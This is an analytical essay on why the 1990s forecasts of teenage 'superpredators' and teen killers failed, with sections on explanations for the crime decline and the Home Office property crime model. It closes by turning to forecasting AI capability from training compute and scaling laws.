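The 1996 report supports the defence in one place, where Fox gives the figure of almost 5,000 on the explicit condition that current offending rates "remain unchanged". But he then said that all else might not be equal, and predicted that given worsening conditions for children "we will likely have many more than 5,000 teen killers per year". He added that even if the surge in teenage homicide rates slowed, future violence might make the current epidemic "pale in comparison". A reader would have taken almost 5,000 for the optimistic end of the range. Fox had already said on CBS in September 1995, in a clip that Retro Report includes, that by 2005 "we may very well have a bloodbath of teenage violence."

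Fox wrote that there was "still time to stem the tide" by reinvesting in schools, recreation, job training and support for families. The dates make it hard to believe that his forecast failed because the country followed this advice and so prevented the violence. The number of teenage offenders fell 29% between 1994 and 1996, too soon for a report published in March 1996 to have had much effect. Fox also wanted to reach the coming generation while it was "still young and impressionable", and he was thinking mainly of the 39 million children under ten. By 2000 the rate had fallen to 9.5, about the same as in 2005, and even the youngest people in the age group in 2000 had been nine or ten when the report appeared. The fall came almost entirely from teenagers who were too old for his remedy. Other responses, such as changes in policing, may have helped, but they were not his main hope.

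Officials seem to have paid little attention to the conditions. The Bureau's online summary of Fox's report says that growth in the juvenile population "will cause a dramatic increase in the level of juvenile violence". The Justice Department's juvenile justice office, OJJDP, wrote of "predictions" that might or might not "become a reality". Keyfitz had described users of population projections doing the same. Fox isn't responsible for other people's summaries, but his own use of the word "likely" made it easy for the Bureau to summarize his report this way.

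He was still giving the warning in 1999, when the teenage rate had fallen to about a third of its peak. He told Education Week (1999) that without preparation, the country could be "blindsided by another increase in youth crime". In the same article, Howard Snyder of the National Center for Juvenile Justice explains that elected officials have a strong incentive to predict the worst. If crime rises, they were right, and if it falls, they get credit for the warning. Forecasters are protected in the same way, but this reasoning leaves out the harm a false alarm can do to other people. Education Week reports that 40 states had by then rewritten their juvenile codes in response to bleak statistics, with measures such as mandatory minimum sentences and trying children as adults.

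## The forecast of 270,000 "superpredators"

John DiIulio, then a political scientist at Princeton, made the other famous forecast of the mid-1990s. He estimated that by 2010 there would be 270,000 more "young predators" on American streets than in 1990, and he called them superpredators. He was counting a type of person, whereas Fox had counted people who had committed one particular crime. In an April 1996 television clip that Retro Report includes, DiIulio defines a superpredator as a juvenile so impulsive and remorseless that he can kill, rape and maim "without giving it a second thought".

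DiIulio got his number by multiplying a population projection by 6%. The 6% came from a study of boys born in 1945.

### Where the 6% came from

Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio describe the study, which used police and school records to follow 9,945 boys who lived in Philadelphia between their tenth and eighteenth birthdays. The researchers classified 627 of the boys (6.3%) as chronic delinquents because they had at least five recorded contacts with the police. These boys accounted for more than half of the cohort's recorded offences.

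Later studies in Philadelphia and other cities found a similar concentration. The concentration is partly built into the method, because boys selected for having the most police contacts will account for a large share of them. Five contacts was also a convenient cutoff, much as a compute threshold is for AI models, and it didn't measure how dangerous a boy was.

James Q. Wilson, who had taught DiIulio at Harvard, used the finding to make a forecast in 1995. *Did Changes in Juvenile Sanctions Reduce Juvenile Crime Rates?* (Zimring and Rushin, 2013) quotes the passage. Wilson expected a million more people aged 14 to 17 by the end of the decade, half of them male. If 6% of those 500,000 boys became repeat offenders, there would be 30,000 more "muggers, killers and thieves".

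That November, DiIulio repeated the estimate in The Weekly Standard, a new conservative magazine, which advertised his article on its cover with the words "ticking crime bomb". In *The Coming of the Super-Predators*, he changed Wilson's figure to "at least 30,000 more murderers, rapists, and muggers", leaving out thieves and turning the estimate into a minimum.

By the spring of 1996 he had a bigger number. In City Journal's *My Black Crime Problem, and Ours*, he wrote that there would be 4.5 million more males aged 17 or under in 2010 than in 1990, and that about 6% of young males become career criminals:

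$$0.06 \times 4{,}500{,}000 = 270{,}000$$

This is nine times Wilson's figure, because DiIulio looked further ahead and counted boys of every age from birth.

### Zimring's objections

That August, Zimring attacked the estimate in *Crying Wolf Over Teen Demons*, published in the Los Angeles Times. He pointed out that nobody had defined a superpredator. DiIulio had described the type vividly, but researchers couldn't use a description of somebody's conscience to decide whom to count. Nobody could therefore have checked in 2010 whether there were 270,000 more superpredators, whereas Fox's forecast was specific enough to be proven wrong.

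Police contacts are also different from violence. Some of the chronic delinquents in Philadelphia had committed violent acts, but many hadn't. In studies of smaller cities, the boys responsible for most police contacts had committed almost no life-threatening violence. The American Prospect (2001) reports that after the rise in youth crime, police were arresting about 470 of every 100,000 people aged 10 to 17 for violent crimes, or less than half of 1%. That figure isn't directly comparable to the Philadelphia one, which covers only boys and their whole childhood, because it includes girls and appears to cover a single year. But even if everyone arrested had been a boy, that would be only about 1% of boys.

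Zimring then applied DiIulio's method to the boys already alive. There were about 32 million males under 18, and 6% of them is 1.9 million. If the method worked, the country already had 1.9 million superpredators, almost twice the number of children referred to juvenile court in the previous year. Another 270,000 would be an increase of 14%, the same as the projected increase in the number of boys. The 270,000 figure sounded alarming largely because DiIulio gave the increase without the total.

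In his best-known objection, Zimring calculated that more of DiIulio's superpredators would be under six in 2010 than over 13, yet about 93% of juvenile arrests for violence occur after age 13. DiIulio's statement that the predators would come "in waves over the next two decades" partly answers this, since he may have been counting boys who would offend eventually. But then they couldn't all be on the streets by 2010, because a boy who was three that year wouldn't turn 14 until 2021.

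A count limited to teenagers would have been much lower. Fox projected that the population aged 14 to 17 would grow by 20% between 1994 and 2005, which implies about 1.4 million extra boys, and 6% of that is roughly 85,000. The dates don't quite match DiIulio's, but this estimate is less than a third of his, and it still rests on the assumption that every boy with five police contacts is violent.

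The population increase in DiIulio's forecast, like the one in Fox's, started from a low point. In his chapter in Zimring and Tanenhaus, Zimring shows that demographers expected the share of the population aged 13 to 17 to rise from 6.7% in 1990 to 7.2% in 2010. That would still be below the 8.7% share in 1960, when crime was low.

### Three times as dangerous

DiIulio also claimed that each generation of crime-prone boys was about three times as dangerous as the one before. He based this on a second Philadelphia study, of boys born in 1958, in which the crime-prone boys committed about three times as much serious crime per head as their counterparts born in 1945. A single comparison between groups born 13 years apart is weak evidence that the next generation would be three times worse again, especially since much of the national crime wave of the 1960s came between the two groups' teenage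 years.

If the claim were true, the number of boys would hardly matter. Suppose the number grows by 14% while the harm done by each crime-prone boy triples. Total harm then rises to 1.14 × 3, or 3.42 times its old level. With both starting values set to 1, the increase of 2.42 divides as follows:

$$\bar r\,\Delta N = 2 \times 0.14 = 0.28$$

$$\bar N\,\Delta r = 1.07 \times 2 = 2.14$$

The composition effect accounts for only 12% of the increase, yet DiIulio wrote in the same paragraph that nothing affects crime rates more than "the number of young males in the population".

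Zimring asks why anyone should expect the share of dangerous boys to stay at 6% if the seriousness of youth crime varies so much. The share could stay constant while each of those boys became worse. But a harm rate that can triple can also fall by two-thirds, and the teenage homicide rate later fell by about that much.

DiIulio attributed the worsening to "moral poverty", meaning growing up without loving, responsible adults who teach right from wrong. If that were the cause, those children should have stayed unusually violent as adults, but their later arrest rates contradict this. Homicide victimization, which closely tracks offending, also provides evidence against his explanation. *Brief of Jeffrey Fagan et al. as Amici Curiae* (Fagan, Baskin and colleagues, 2012) reports a comparison of victimization rates among black males born in 1969, 1974, 1977 and 1981. All four groups had high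 rates during the violent years, and by 1998 their rates had dropped to the lower levels that the oldest group had earlier.

### How the idea spread

The word spread quickly. In a review its journalists call non-scientific, The Marshall Project found 281 uses of "superpredator" in 40 leading newspapers and magazines from 1995 to 2000. In more than three in five of them, the idea went unchallenged. The Chicago Tribune gave its entire op-ed page to a reprint of DiIulio's article. Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, used the word in a national radio address in July 1996, and Hillary Clinton used it in a speech the same year. Bill McCollum, who chaired the House subcommittee on crime, warned Congress about "today's enormous cohort of five-year-olds".

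Few academics objected in public. Zimring recalls that most of them stayed silent, apparently including the researchers whose studies had supplied the 6%.

Meanwhile, by Zimring and Rushin's count, 47 states made juvenile justice more punitive between 1992 and 1997. The exceptions were Nebraska, New York and Vermont. Of the 47, 45 made it easier to try juveniles in adult criminal courts, and 30 gave judges wider sentencing powers in juvenile cases.

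Most of the juvenile crime laws came too early for the superpredator forecast to have caused them. Fagan and colleagues report that 48 states changed their laws on violent or serious juvenile crime between 1992 and 1995, and DiIulio's article appeared in the last weeks of 1995. New York had started the trend in 1978, after a 15-year-old killed two people on the subway. The Marshall Project's journalists reasonably write that the fear of superpredators gave legislatures "a new push". A bill in Congress was named the Violent Youth Predator Act of 1996, but it didn't pass.

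Zimring doubts that fear of crime was the main motive. The simplest way to send more teenagers to adult court is to lower the age at which adult court begins. Only two states lowered it from 18 to 17, and none lowered it by two years. Instead, many states let prosecutors choose the court, either directly or through their choice of charge. Previously, prosecutors had needed to persuade a judge. Zimring thinks they mainly wanted the kind of power over juvenile cases that they already had over adult ones, and public alarm helped them get it.

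The legal changes also continued after the alarm had faded. California voters approved Proposition 21, a long list of such changes, in March 2000, when the teenage homicide rate was less than a third of its peak. According to Zimring, states reversed none of the earlier changes in the decade after 1995.

### Race and the cost

DiIulio's City Journal essay was about black crime, and he wrote that as many as half of the superpredators "could be young black males". His own method gives a smaller share. He expected the number of black boys to grow by 26% and the number of white boys by 8%. Black children were then about 15% of American children, so black boys would make up little more than a quarter of the 4.5 million. To reach half, he had to assume that black boys would become predators at more than twice the rate of other boys. He said that the black crime rate was rising, but he gave no figure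 that would justify that assumption.

Kim Taylor-Thompson, a law professor, told The Marshall Project that the "superpredator" language began to suspend "our feelings of empathy towards young people of color". Journalists had already used animal imagery a few years earlier, when they wrote of a "wolf pack" after police arrested five black and Hispanic teenagers for a rape in Central Park. The teenagers were convicted and later exonerated.

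Derrick Hardaway of Chicago was one of the teenagers who received an adult sentence. In 1994, when he was 14, he waited in a car while his older brother shot an 11-year-old boy on a gang's orders. A court sentenced him to 45 years in 1996, at the height of the coverage, and he left prison in 2016. His case can't show that the forecast lengthened anyone's sentence, because Illinois had been toughening its laws since 1982. But Steve Drizin, who defended teenagers in Chicago in the 1990s, says the word "superpredator" had "a profound effect" on how judges and prosecutors saw his clients.

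### The retraction

By February 2001 DiIulio was running a White House office that supported religious charities. *As Ex-Theorist on Young 'Superpredators,' Bush Aide Has Regrets* (Becker, 2001) quotes him on the forecast: "Thank God we were wrong." He still defended his data. He said he was sorry for "any unintended consequences" but was not responsible for teenagers going to prison.

DiIulio told Becker that he had changed his mind while praying on Palm Sunday in 1996, and that afterwards he "couldn't write fast enough to curb the reaction". The change seems to have been less sudden. He told an interviewer that summer that the word had got away from him, but Fagan and colleagues quote a July 1996 article in which he was still warning of "the growing threat of juvenile super-predators".

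He had never recommended only prison, though. He ended his 1995 article with the advice "Build churches, not jails", shortly after estimating that the country would need to incarcerate at least 150,000 juveniles, up from nearly 58,000 in 1991.

He was blunter in his later interview with Retro Report, saying that "the superpredator idea was wrong" and that the predictions were off by a factor of four, because youth violence had halved instead of doubling.

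In January 2012, DiIulio, Fox and Wilson, who had all predicted a surge in youth violence, signed a brief to the Supreme Court alongside their main critic, Zimring. The brief was for Miller v. Alabama and a companion case, which asked whether states could sentence juveniles to life without parole for homicide. Its 46 academic signatories told the court that the superpredator was a myth and the predictions of future youth violence were "baseless". A brief is advocacy, and people who sign one may not endorse every sentence. DiIulio thought the arguments "a bit one sided" but agreed with the conclusion. That June the court ruled against automatic life sentences of this kind, and it later applied the decision to more than 2,000 people already serving them.

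### Did the warning prevent the wave?

A forecast can fail because people acted on it. If engineers warn of a flood and the town builds a wall, the town stays dry, and anyone can check the river's height to see whether the town needed the wall. We can't directly observe how much crime would have occurred without a warning, so we have to use dates and comparison groups to test the claim that the warning worked.

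McCollum made that claim as attorney general of Florida in a 2010 Supreme Court case about life sentences. He argued that Florida and over forty other states had confronted juvenile crime and that their strategies "worked". As evidence, he cited a 61% fall between 1993 and 2005 in serious violent offences by people aged 12 to 17.

DiIulio's warning, like Fox's, came too late to have started the fall in juvenile murder arrests. According to OJJDP's *Juvenile Justice Reform Initiatives in the States*, the juvenile arrest rate for murder dropped 23% after 1993, including 14% in 1995 alone. The laws could still have contributed, because states had begun passing them in 1992.

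To test whether the laws deterred juveniles, Zimring and Rushin compared them with people aged 18 to 24, who already went to adult court and so weren't affected. If the laws did deter juveniles, their homicide rate should have fallen faster or further than the older group's. In the states that passed such laws, the two rates moved together, with a correlation of 0.94 while they were rising and 0.97 while they were falling. Zimring and Rushin conclude that whatever lowered one rate was also lowering the other.

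This is good evidence, but a correlation shows only that two rates move together, not how far each one moves. In the Bureau of Justice Statistics' figures, the homicide rate fell 70% at ages 14 to 17 between 1994 and 2005, but only 38% at ages 18 to 24 between 1994 and 2004. McCollum could have pointed to that gap. However, the teenage rate had also risen much more, and both groups ended up near their 1984 rates, so the larger fall looks like the reversal of a larger rise. The laws may still have had an effect too small to detect in national figures.

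Comparisons between states don't support McCollum either. Fagan and colleagues report that Texas greatly increased the number of juveniles it locked up between 1997 and 2007 while California reduced its number, yet juvenile crime trends were very similar in both. The states that cut juvenile confinement most had slightly larger falls in juvenile violence than the national average. This doesn't prove that confinement is useless, since a fall in crime also leaves fewer juveniles to confine.

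Earlier transfer laws seem to have had little effect. New York's 1978 law sent 13-year-olds accused of murder, and 14-year-olds accused of some other violent crimes, to adult court. Researchers compared arrests before and after the law, using children in Philadelphia and slightly older offenders in New York as control groups, and found no effect on serious juvenile crime. A study of a similar law in Idaho also found no effect. Transfer may even increase reoffending. One comparison of similar young offenders in two states, which Zimring and Rushin cite, found that those sent to adult court were 39% more likely to be rearrested.

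The best evidence that punishment deters teenagers comes from Levitt's *Juvenile Crime and Punishment* (1998). Violent crime grew almost twice as fast among juveniles as among adults between 1978 and 1993, and Levitt estimates that changes in relative punishment can explain 60% of the difference. According to NBER's *Juvenile Crime Rates are Related to Punishment*, the number of prisoners per violent crime was comparable for juveniles and adults in 1978, but by 1993 it was only half as high for juveniles. But this number falls automatically when crime grows faster than the number of prison places, so rising crime may explain some of the apparent leniency.

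Levitt also found sharp changes in offending when teenagers reached the age for adult court. Lee and McCrary, cited by Fagan and colleagues, found no clear deterrent effect at that age. Arora (2018) suggests in *Juvenile Crime and Anticipated Punishment* that such studies might miss a deterrent effect because younger teenagers may already commit fewer crimes, expecting harsher treatment later. Consistent with this, Arora finds that recent policy changes led to significantly more arrests of 13- to 16-year-olds for some offences.

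Whether harsher punishment deters teenagers is therefore still disputed. But DiIulio described superpredators as fearing "neither the stigma of arrest nor the pain of imprisonment". If he was right, the threat of adult court wouldn't have stopped them, and the laws could have worked only by locking them up.

Zimring complained in 1996 that the alarmists were playing "heads-I-win, tails-you-lose". Snyder later said much the same of elected officials. The alarmists could also dismiss good news as temporary. DiIulio began his City Journal essay by acknowledging that violent crime was down in New York and many other cities, then explained why nobody should celebrate. Fox told Time, "This is the calm before the crime storm."

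Zimring later wrote that the prediction "cannot be falsified, currently or ever". That is true of the original prediction, but the claim that the laws prevented the wave turned out to be partly testable, because the laws happened to cover only some ages. Forecasters who want credit for preventing something could set up a similar test in advance. Someone who warns that AI will increase fraud, for example, could name the countries that a proposed rule won't cover and predict how much fraud will rise there.

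## Why crime fell, and how much age structure explained

Fox and DiIulio failed to foresee a fall in crime that extended far beyond teenagers. Between 1991 and 2000, the FBI's violent crime rate fell 33%, its property crime rate 30% and its murder rate 44%. By 2020, according to Rosenfeld, the rates were about 398 violent crimes and 1,958 property crimes per 100,000 people, 48% and 62% below their 1991 levels. In New York City, violent crime dropped by three-quarters between 1990 and 2009.

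The teenage population was growing for much of this time, but teenagers are only one part of the age structure. Measuring how much age explains requires counting adults too.

### How much age can explain

Levitt (1999), in *The limited role of changing age structure in explaining aggregate crime rates*, estimated how shifts in the age distribution since 1960 had affected crime. Even the baby boom changed crime rates by no more than 1% a year. That would add up to a large change over twenty years, about 22%, but it is much too slow to explain the decline in the 1990s. From 1991 to 2000, the violent crime rate fell by an average of 4.4% a year and the murder rate by 6.2%.

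Levitt also projected that changes in age structure would slightly reduce crime per head between 1995 and 2010. People who predicted a crime wave had counted the extra crimes expected from a growing number of teenagers but ignored the expected drop among adults. Steffensmeier and Harer likewise concluded that age composition would not produce a crime explosion in the early 21st century. Counting all age groups therefore gave a weak but correct indication of the direction of crime. But both papers came out in August 1999, when crime had been falling for years and it was easier not to worry about the growing number of teenagers.

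Marvell and Moody had already played down age's role during the earlier rise, using state data for 1971 to 1988. They related yearly changes in each state's crime rate to changes in the size of seven age groups, and added a separate term for each year to capture anything that affected the whole country at once. If burglary rose in two states in 1986, but rose less in the one losing young people faster, their method would attribute the shared rise to the year and only the difference between the states to age.

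Where Marvell and Moody found that an age group had a clear effect, a 1% increase in its share of the population typically raised crime by between 0.5% and 1%. The effects were clearest for rape, robbery, larceny and burglary, while the homicide results were too uncertain to support a conclusion. But the year effects, which reflect whatever the model leaves out, were typically larger, with unusually big increases in 1973–75, 1979–80 and 1985–88. Marvell and Moody couldn't say what had caused these increases. The omitted factors may include changes in imprisonment or in how often victims call the police. They concluded that age trends were not a sound basis for forecasting crime.

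They also found that the ages that raised crime were somewhat older than the ages at which police made most arrests. One possible reason is that people in their late twenties and thirties have more worth stealing. If so, age structure affects the number of potential victims as well as offenders, and a forecaster who uses only arrest tables may choose the wrong age groups.

Between 1946 and 2024, the share of Americans aged 15 to 24 correlated with the homicide rate at 0.64, according to *Demography is Not Destiny*. If a larger young population was driving homicide up, young people should also have made up a larger share of murder arrests when they were a larger share of the population, but the correlation between the two shares was 0.01. This suggests that much of the 0.64 correlation came from other things that changed at the same time. It doesn't prove that the composition effect is zero,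 since the crack years alone could have hidden it.

Comparisons between places are even less consistent. Some studies find more homicide where there are more young people, some find less, and some find no difference. McCall, Land and colleagues (2013), in *The Age Structure-Crime Rate Relationship*, thought the relationship might depend on what the young people were doing. They picked out two groups from more than 800 American cities in 1980, 1990 and 2000. In one, an above-average share of 16- to 19-year-olds were out of school, work and the military, and few residents were in college. The other group had the opposite profile and included many college towns.

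The table uses their results to show approximately how much the homicide rate differed when the share of residents aged 15 to 29 was one percentage point higher, after controlling for poverty, segregation, unemployment and other conditions.

| | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cities | −1.6% | −0.9% | −1.6% |
| Cities with many disengaged teenagers | +6.2% | +7.1% | +4.0% |
| Cities with many college students | −2.0% | −2.2% | −1.2% |

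The two groups have opposite signs in all three years, although the last figure is only marginally significant. Students count towards both the young share and college enrolment, so the bottom row may mostly show that students rarely commit homicide. The study also compares cities at one date, which is weak evidence about what happens when a country's age structure changes. Still, the result is a problem for forecasts that assume each extra 20-year-old adds a fixed amount of crime.

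### Rival explanations

If age explains little of the fall in crime, other factors must explain the rest, and criminologists have proposed many. *Understanding Crime Trends*, a National Academies report, diagrams them, including drug markets, guns, alcohol, police numbers, prisons, wages and immigration. It says that at least one of these surely had a large influence, and asks why nobody knows anything more definite.

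Imprisonment keeps offenders from burgling houses, and the threat of it may deter others. Rosenfeld and Levin found that property crime and robbery fell as the prison population grew. Rosenfeld concludes from the wider research that more imprisonment probably reduces crime, but that the effect is generally small and shrinks further when a country already locks up many people. The effect is also hard to measure, because crime affects the number of prisoners too.

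James Q. Wilson, whose forecast DiIulio had enlarged, later attributed the fall in crime to smarter policing, along with imprisonment, better home security and less drug use. We can't tell from a national fall how much each of the four contributed. Hope (2007) points out in *Conceptualising the Trend in Burglary in England and Wales* that burglary also fell in many other rich countries. One country's police reforms therefore probably weren't the whole cause. Policing could still have contributed, since the falls began at different times and every country has police.

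**The end of the crack epidemic.** If crack and the guns that came with it caused the surge in youth homicide, their decline could have ended the surge. This explanation fits the ages involved, but the end of the epidemic could only return crime to its level before crack arrived. By 2000, the murder rate was 30% below its 1984 level, and the property crime rate was 19% below. Homicide among people aged 35 to 49 had also been falling since 1980, before the epidemic began.

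Zimring's suggestion that youth homicide might return to normal has a similar limit. It describes what happened to teenagers very well. In 1984 the homicide rate at ages 14 to 17 was 41% of the rate at ages 18 to 24. That ratio reached 76% in 1994 and was below 40% again by 2004. But the suggestion doesn't explain why rates fell, and it leaves out the adults whose rates dropped below anything that had recently been normal.

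**The economy.** Robbery and burglary tended to rise during recessions in Britain between 1857 and 1913 and in the United States between 1933 and 1982, so economic growth in the 1990s may have helped reduce crime. But most studies find that the economy has little effect on homicide, which fell the most. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2008–2009 recession, when robbery fell 10% and property crime fell 7% while unemployment rose sharply.

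Rosenfeld argues that inflation matters more than unemployment. When prices rise, shoppers look for cheaper goods, and some of the cheapest are stolen, so thieves find more buyers. In 2009 American consumer prices fell for the first time in over fifty years. Inflation and property crime both rose between 1960 and 1990 and fell afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation alone is weak evidence, since any two trends that rise and then fall at about the same times will look related. Rosenfeld and Levin's statistical model is better evidence, because in it inflation predicted changes in property crime and robbery more reliably than unemployment or growth did.

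**Lead and abortion.** Both explanations concern early childhood. Lead exposure can harm children's development, and Reyes estimated in 2007 that reducing it had lowered violent crime by 56%. Donohue and Levitt argued in 2001 that legal abortion had led to fewer unplanned births and better childhoods, and that this explained as much as half of the fall in crime. The studies measure different things, but taken at face value they leave almost nothing for prisons, police, crack or the economy to explain. Rosenfeld thinks neither claim has stood up well to later research.

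The abortion claim is hard to reconcile with the timing of youth homicide. The Supreme Court legalised abortion nationwide in 1973. People aged 14 to 17 in 1994 were born after that, yet their homicide rate was more than three times that of the same age group in 1984, who were born before it. Joyce (2009), in *Abortion and Crime*, reports that criminologists largely dismiss the theory because of patterns like this. Donohue and Levitt can reply that crack arrived in between, and that the 1994 rate would have been even higher without legalisation. A fairer test compares states where abortion rates changed by different amounts, and people born before and after legalisation. Joyce (2009), in *A Simple Test of Abortion and Crime*, ran this test and found no meaningful association between abortion and crime rates at particular ages.

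Even in hindsight, nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall in crime each cause produced, because many of the proposed causes changed in the same decade and there was only one such decade to study.

### Period effects and cohort effects

Lead and abortion would work through cohort effects, because they change people born in particular years. Crack, policing and the economy would work mainly through period effects. Forecasters have some warning of a violent cohort, since people who offend heavily at 16 can be expected to offend heavily at 26, but a period effect may begin or end without any.

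Unfortunately, the arithmetic makes the two hard to separate. A person's birth year $c$ is the current year $t$ minus their age $a$. Suppose the offending rate $r$ falls by about 2% a year at every age, and $f(a)$ describes the age pattern:

$$\ln r = f(a) - 0.02\,t = [f(a) - 0.02\,a] - 0.02\,c$$

In the middle expression, each calendar year is 2% safer than the last. In the right-hand one, each birth year is 2% less criminal than the one before, and people give up crime a little faster as they age. Both fit the data perfectly, so researchers have to add an assumption to choose between them, and reasonable assumptions give different answers.

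According to Rosenfeld, Spelman (2022) used his own method and attributed most of the 1990s fall in crime, and most of the rise before it, to period effects. He attributed the trends after 2000 to age and cohort effects. By contrast, O'Brien and Stockard, in *Can Cohort Replacement Explain Changes in the Relationship Between Age and Homicide*, attribute nearly half of the surge in youth homicide to newer cohorts replacing older ones. Their estimate still leaves slightly more than half to other causes, so the two findings disagree less than they seem to.

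O'Brien revisited the problem in *Homicide Arrest Rate Trends in the United States* (2019), which covers arrests from 1965 to 2015. *Demography is Not Destiny* cites it as evidence that the surge was probably a period effect, but also for the finding that cohorts since the mid-1980s have been more prone to homicide. Lu and Luo (2021) provide the evidence that the teenagers of the crack years had ordinary arrest rates later in life.

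Researchers also disagree about whether people in large generations commit more crime. The economist Richard Easterlin argued that they do, because they face crowded classrooms, more competition for jobs and less adult supervision. If he was right, a baby boom would raise both exposure and the harm rate, and a constant-rate projection would be too low. O'Brien, Stockard and Isaacson (1999), in *The Enduring Effects of Cohort Characteristics on Age-Specific Homicide Rates, 1960–1995*, linked youth homicide to the relative size of a cohort and to the share of its members born to unmarried mothers. Levitt found no evidence that people in larger cohorts commit more crime. Evidence from the crack years supports Levitt on cohort size, since the teenagers whose homicide rate tripled belonged to a small generation.

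Robert Sampson's *Marked by Time* (2026) is about how social change has transformed crime and the lives of young Americans. *Demography is Not Destiny* applies his argument to say that young people are more likely than older people to offend, but how much more likely depends on the society they grow up in. An age-crime curve measured in one decade may therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### A model with more variables

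Rosenfeld blames the failed forecasts of the 1990s on projecting the size of the adolescent population without a verifiable model of what drives crime. Britain's Home Office had such a model, and in November 1999 it published its first three-year projections of property crime in England and Wales.

Garside's *Is it the Economy?* explains how the model worked. Its long-run level of property crime depended on the stock of goods available to steal and the number of young men. Each 1% increase in the stock of goods raised property crime by 2%, and each 1% increase in the number of young men raised it by 1%. When actual crime was below this long-run level, the model predicted that it would climb back, which economists call error correction. After several years of falling crime, property crime was well below the long-run level.

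Bennetto (1999), in *Crime to rise by a third during next two years*, reported projections that burglary would rise by about 26% and theft by about 30% by the end of 2001. In the best case, property crime would rise 17%. The number of young men was expected to grow by only 4%, so demography accounted for about four percentage points of the projected increase in burglary. Most of the rest came from the growing stock of goods and the expected return to normal.

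*Modelling and predicting recorded property crime trends in England and Wales* (2003) reports that property crime rose in 1999, but by less than projected, and that burglary kept falling. Hope puts the fall in recorded residential burglary at around 20% between 1998 and 2001. His figure covers only homes, while the projection covered all burglary, but the model still got the direction of burglary wrong.

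In *Forecasting residential burglary* (2003), Deadman built several models and found that error correction was the main reason some of them predicted an increase in burglary. Simple time-series models, which project a series from its own past values, predicted substantially fewer burglaries and were more accurate.

This complicates the lesson of Fox's forecast. Fox assumed that a record-high rate would last, and he would have done much better to expect a return to normal. The Home Office did expect one, but would have done better to give more weight to the recent trend. Continuity bias is a real error, but expecting a return to normal can be one too, especially when "normal" is based on decades that may no longer be relevant. Still, Deadman could find the part of the Home Office model that had failed, which was an advantage over DiIulio's multiplication.

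Jack Straw, the Home Secretary, told Parliament that the projections were "not forecasts of what we as a Government believe will or should happen". He also warned that without effective measures theft would rise by 40%, the statisticians' upper figure. An opposition spokesman accused him of preparing to present a smaller rise as a success.

The projections left out the effect of crime-reduction programmes, so perhaps those programmes made them wrong. Hope tested this by splitting the victimisation rate into two parts:

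$$\frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{households}} = \frac{\text{victims}}{\text{households}} \times \frac{\text{incidents}}{\text{victims}}$$

Government programmes had concentrated on people who suffered repeated burglaries, so they should mainly have reduced the number of burglaries per victim. But that number stayed fairly stable in the national victim survey. Burglary fell because a smaller share of households were burgled at all. Hope concludes that the programmes probably had a negligible effect on the national trend.

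Hope thinks households themselves did more to reduce burglary. When burglary rises, people buy locks and alarms, which make burglary harder and bring the rate back down. The turnover of British security equipment makers grew almost fivefold between 1983 and 2003. As burglary fell, the share of burglaries that were only attempts rose, as one would expect if more burglars were meeting good locks. In one survey, 82% of the general population had window locks, compared with 38% of burglary victims. People who buy locks also tend to be better off, so that comparison may exaggerate what locks achieve. But if Hope is even partly right, rising harm leads people to take precautions that reduce it, and a model that holds its relationships fixed will not capture that response.

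By 2004 the Home Office was using a different model, in which 1% faster growth in the young male share of the population would add about 0.5% to the growth of crime, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (2004). The earlier model used the number of young men, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the estimated effect of demography seems to have roughly halved within five years.

### The jump in 2020

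The American homicide rate rose 30% in 2020, the largest one-year increase on record. It had risen 11.4% in 2015, the largest increase since 1968. Neither increase followed a surge in the number of young people, whose share of the population had been roughly flat since 2000. The increases were spread more evenly across age groups than the rise of the late 1980s.

Rosenfeld points out that whatever caused such sudden jumps must have changed quickly too. This rules out age structure as the main cause, along with most of the slow-moving variables in standard crime models. The pandemic and the unrest after police killed George Floyd are the most likely causes, but he says there is still no widely accepted explanation.

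Some commentators argued that demoralised police had stopped doing their jobs. Police did make fewer arrests and stops in 2020, but Rosenfeld attributes this mostly to illness and distancing rules. Another theory is that people who distrust the police settle disputes themselves. The share of black Americans with high confidence in the police fell from 30% in 2014–19 to 19% in 2020, while the share of white Americans fell only from 60% to 56%. Yet homicide rose in both groups, so lost confidence explains at most part of the increase. Robbery, burglary and larceny fell at the height of the pandemic, when shops were shut and people were at home, so a single forecast that "crime" would rise or fall would have been wrong about some offences.

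Violent crime has fallen in most cities from its pandemic-era highs, according to R Street Institute's *America’s crime problem hasn’t grown, but it has aged*. The FBI's national violent crime rate fell from about 398 per 100,000 in 2020 to about 359 in 2024, or about 2.5% a year. That is two and a half times the largest annual effect that Levitt attributed to the baby boom.

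## Projecting AI capability and danger from training compute

Criminologists liked population figures because they could count future teenagers in advance. Training compute appeals to AI forecasters for a similar reason, since it is much easier to measure than what a model can do. Forecasters can estimate it without testing the model if they know how many chips the developer used, how fast the chips run and how long they ran. Training compute has also grown steadily. According to *Forecasting*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, the compute behind leading models has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2010.

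A forecaster still needs a link between compute and performance. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, seem to provide one.

### What a scaling law predicts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss is its average error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

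Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. (Hoffmann and colleagues write $N$ for parameters, but $N$ already stands for exposure.) $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants estimated from the data. The three terms are:

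- $E$, the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because text is partly unpredictable.
- $A/P^{\alpha}$, the extra loss because the model has a limited size.
- $B/D^{\beta}$, the extra loss because training stops after a limited amount of text.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training compute is roughly $6PD$.

The published constants were wrong, although the form of the equation held up. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The corrected values are $E$ = 1.817, $A$ = 482, $\alpha$ = 0.348, $B$ = 2,085 and $\beta$ = 0.366.

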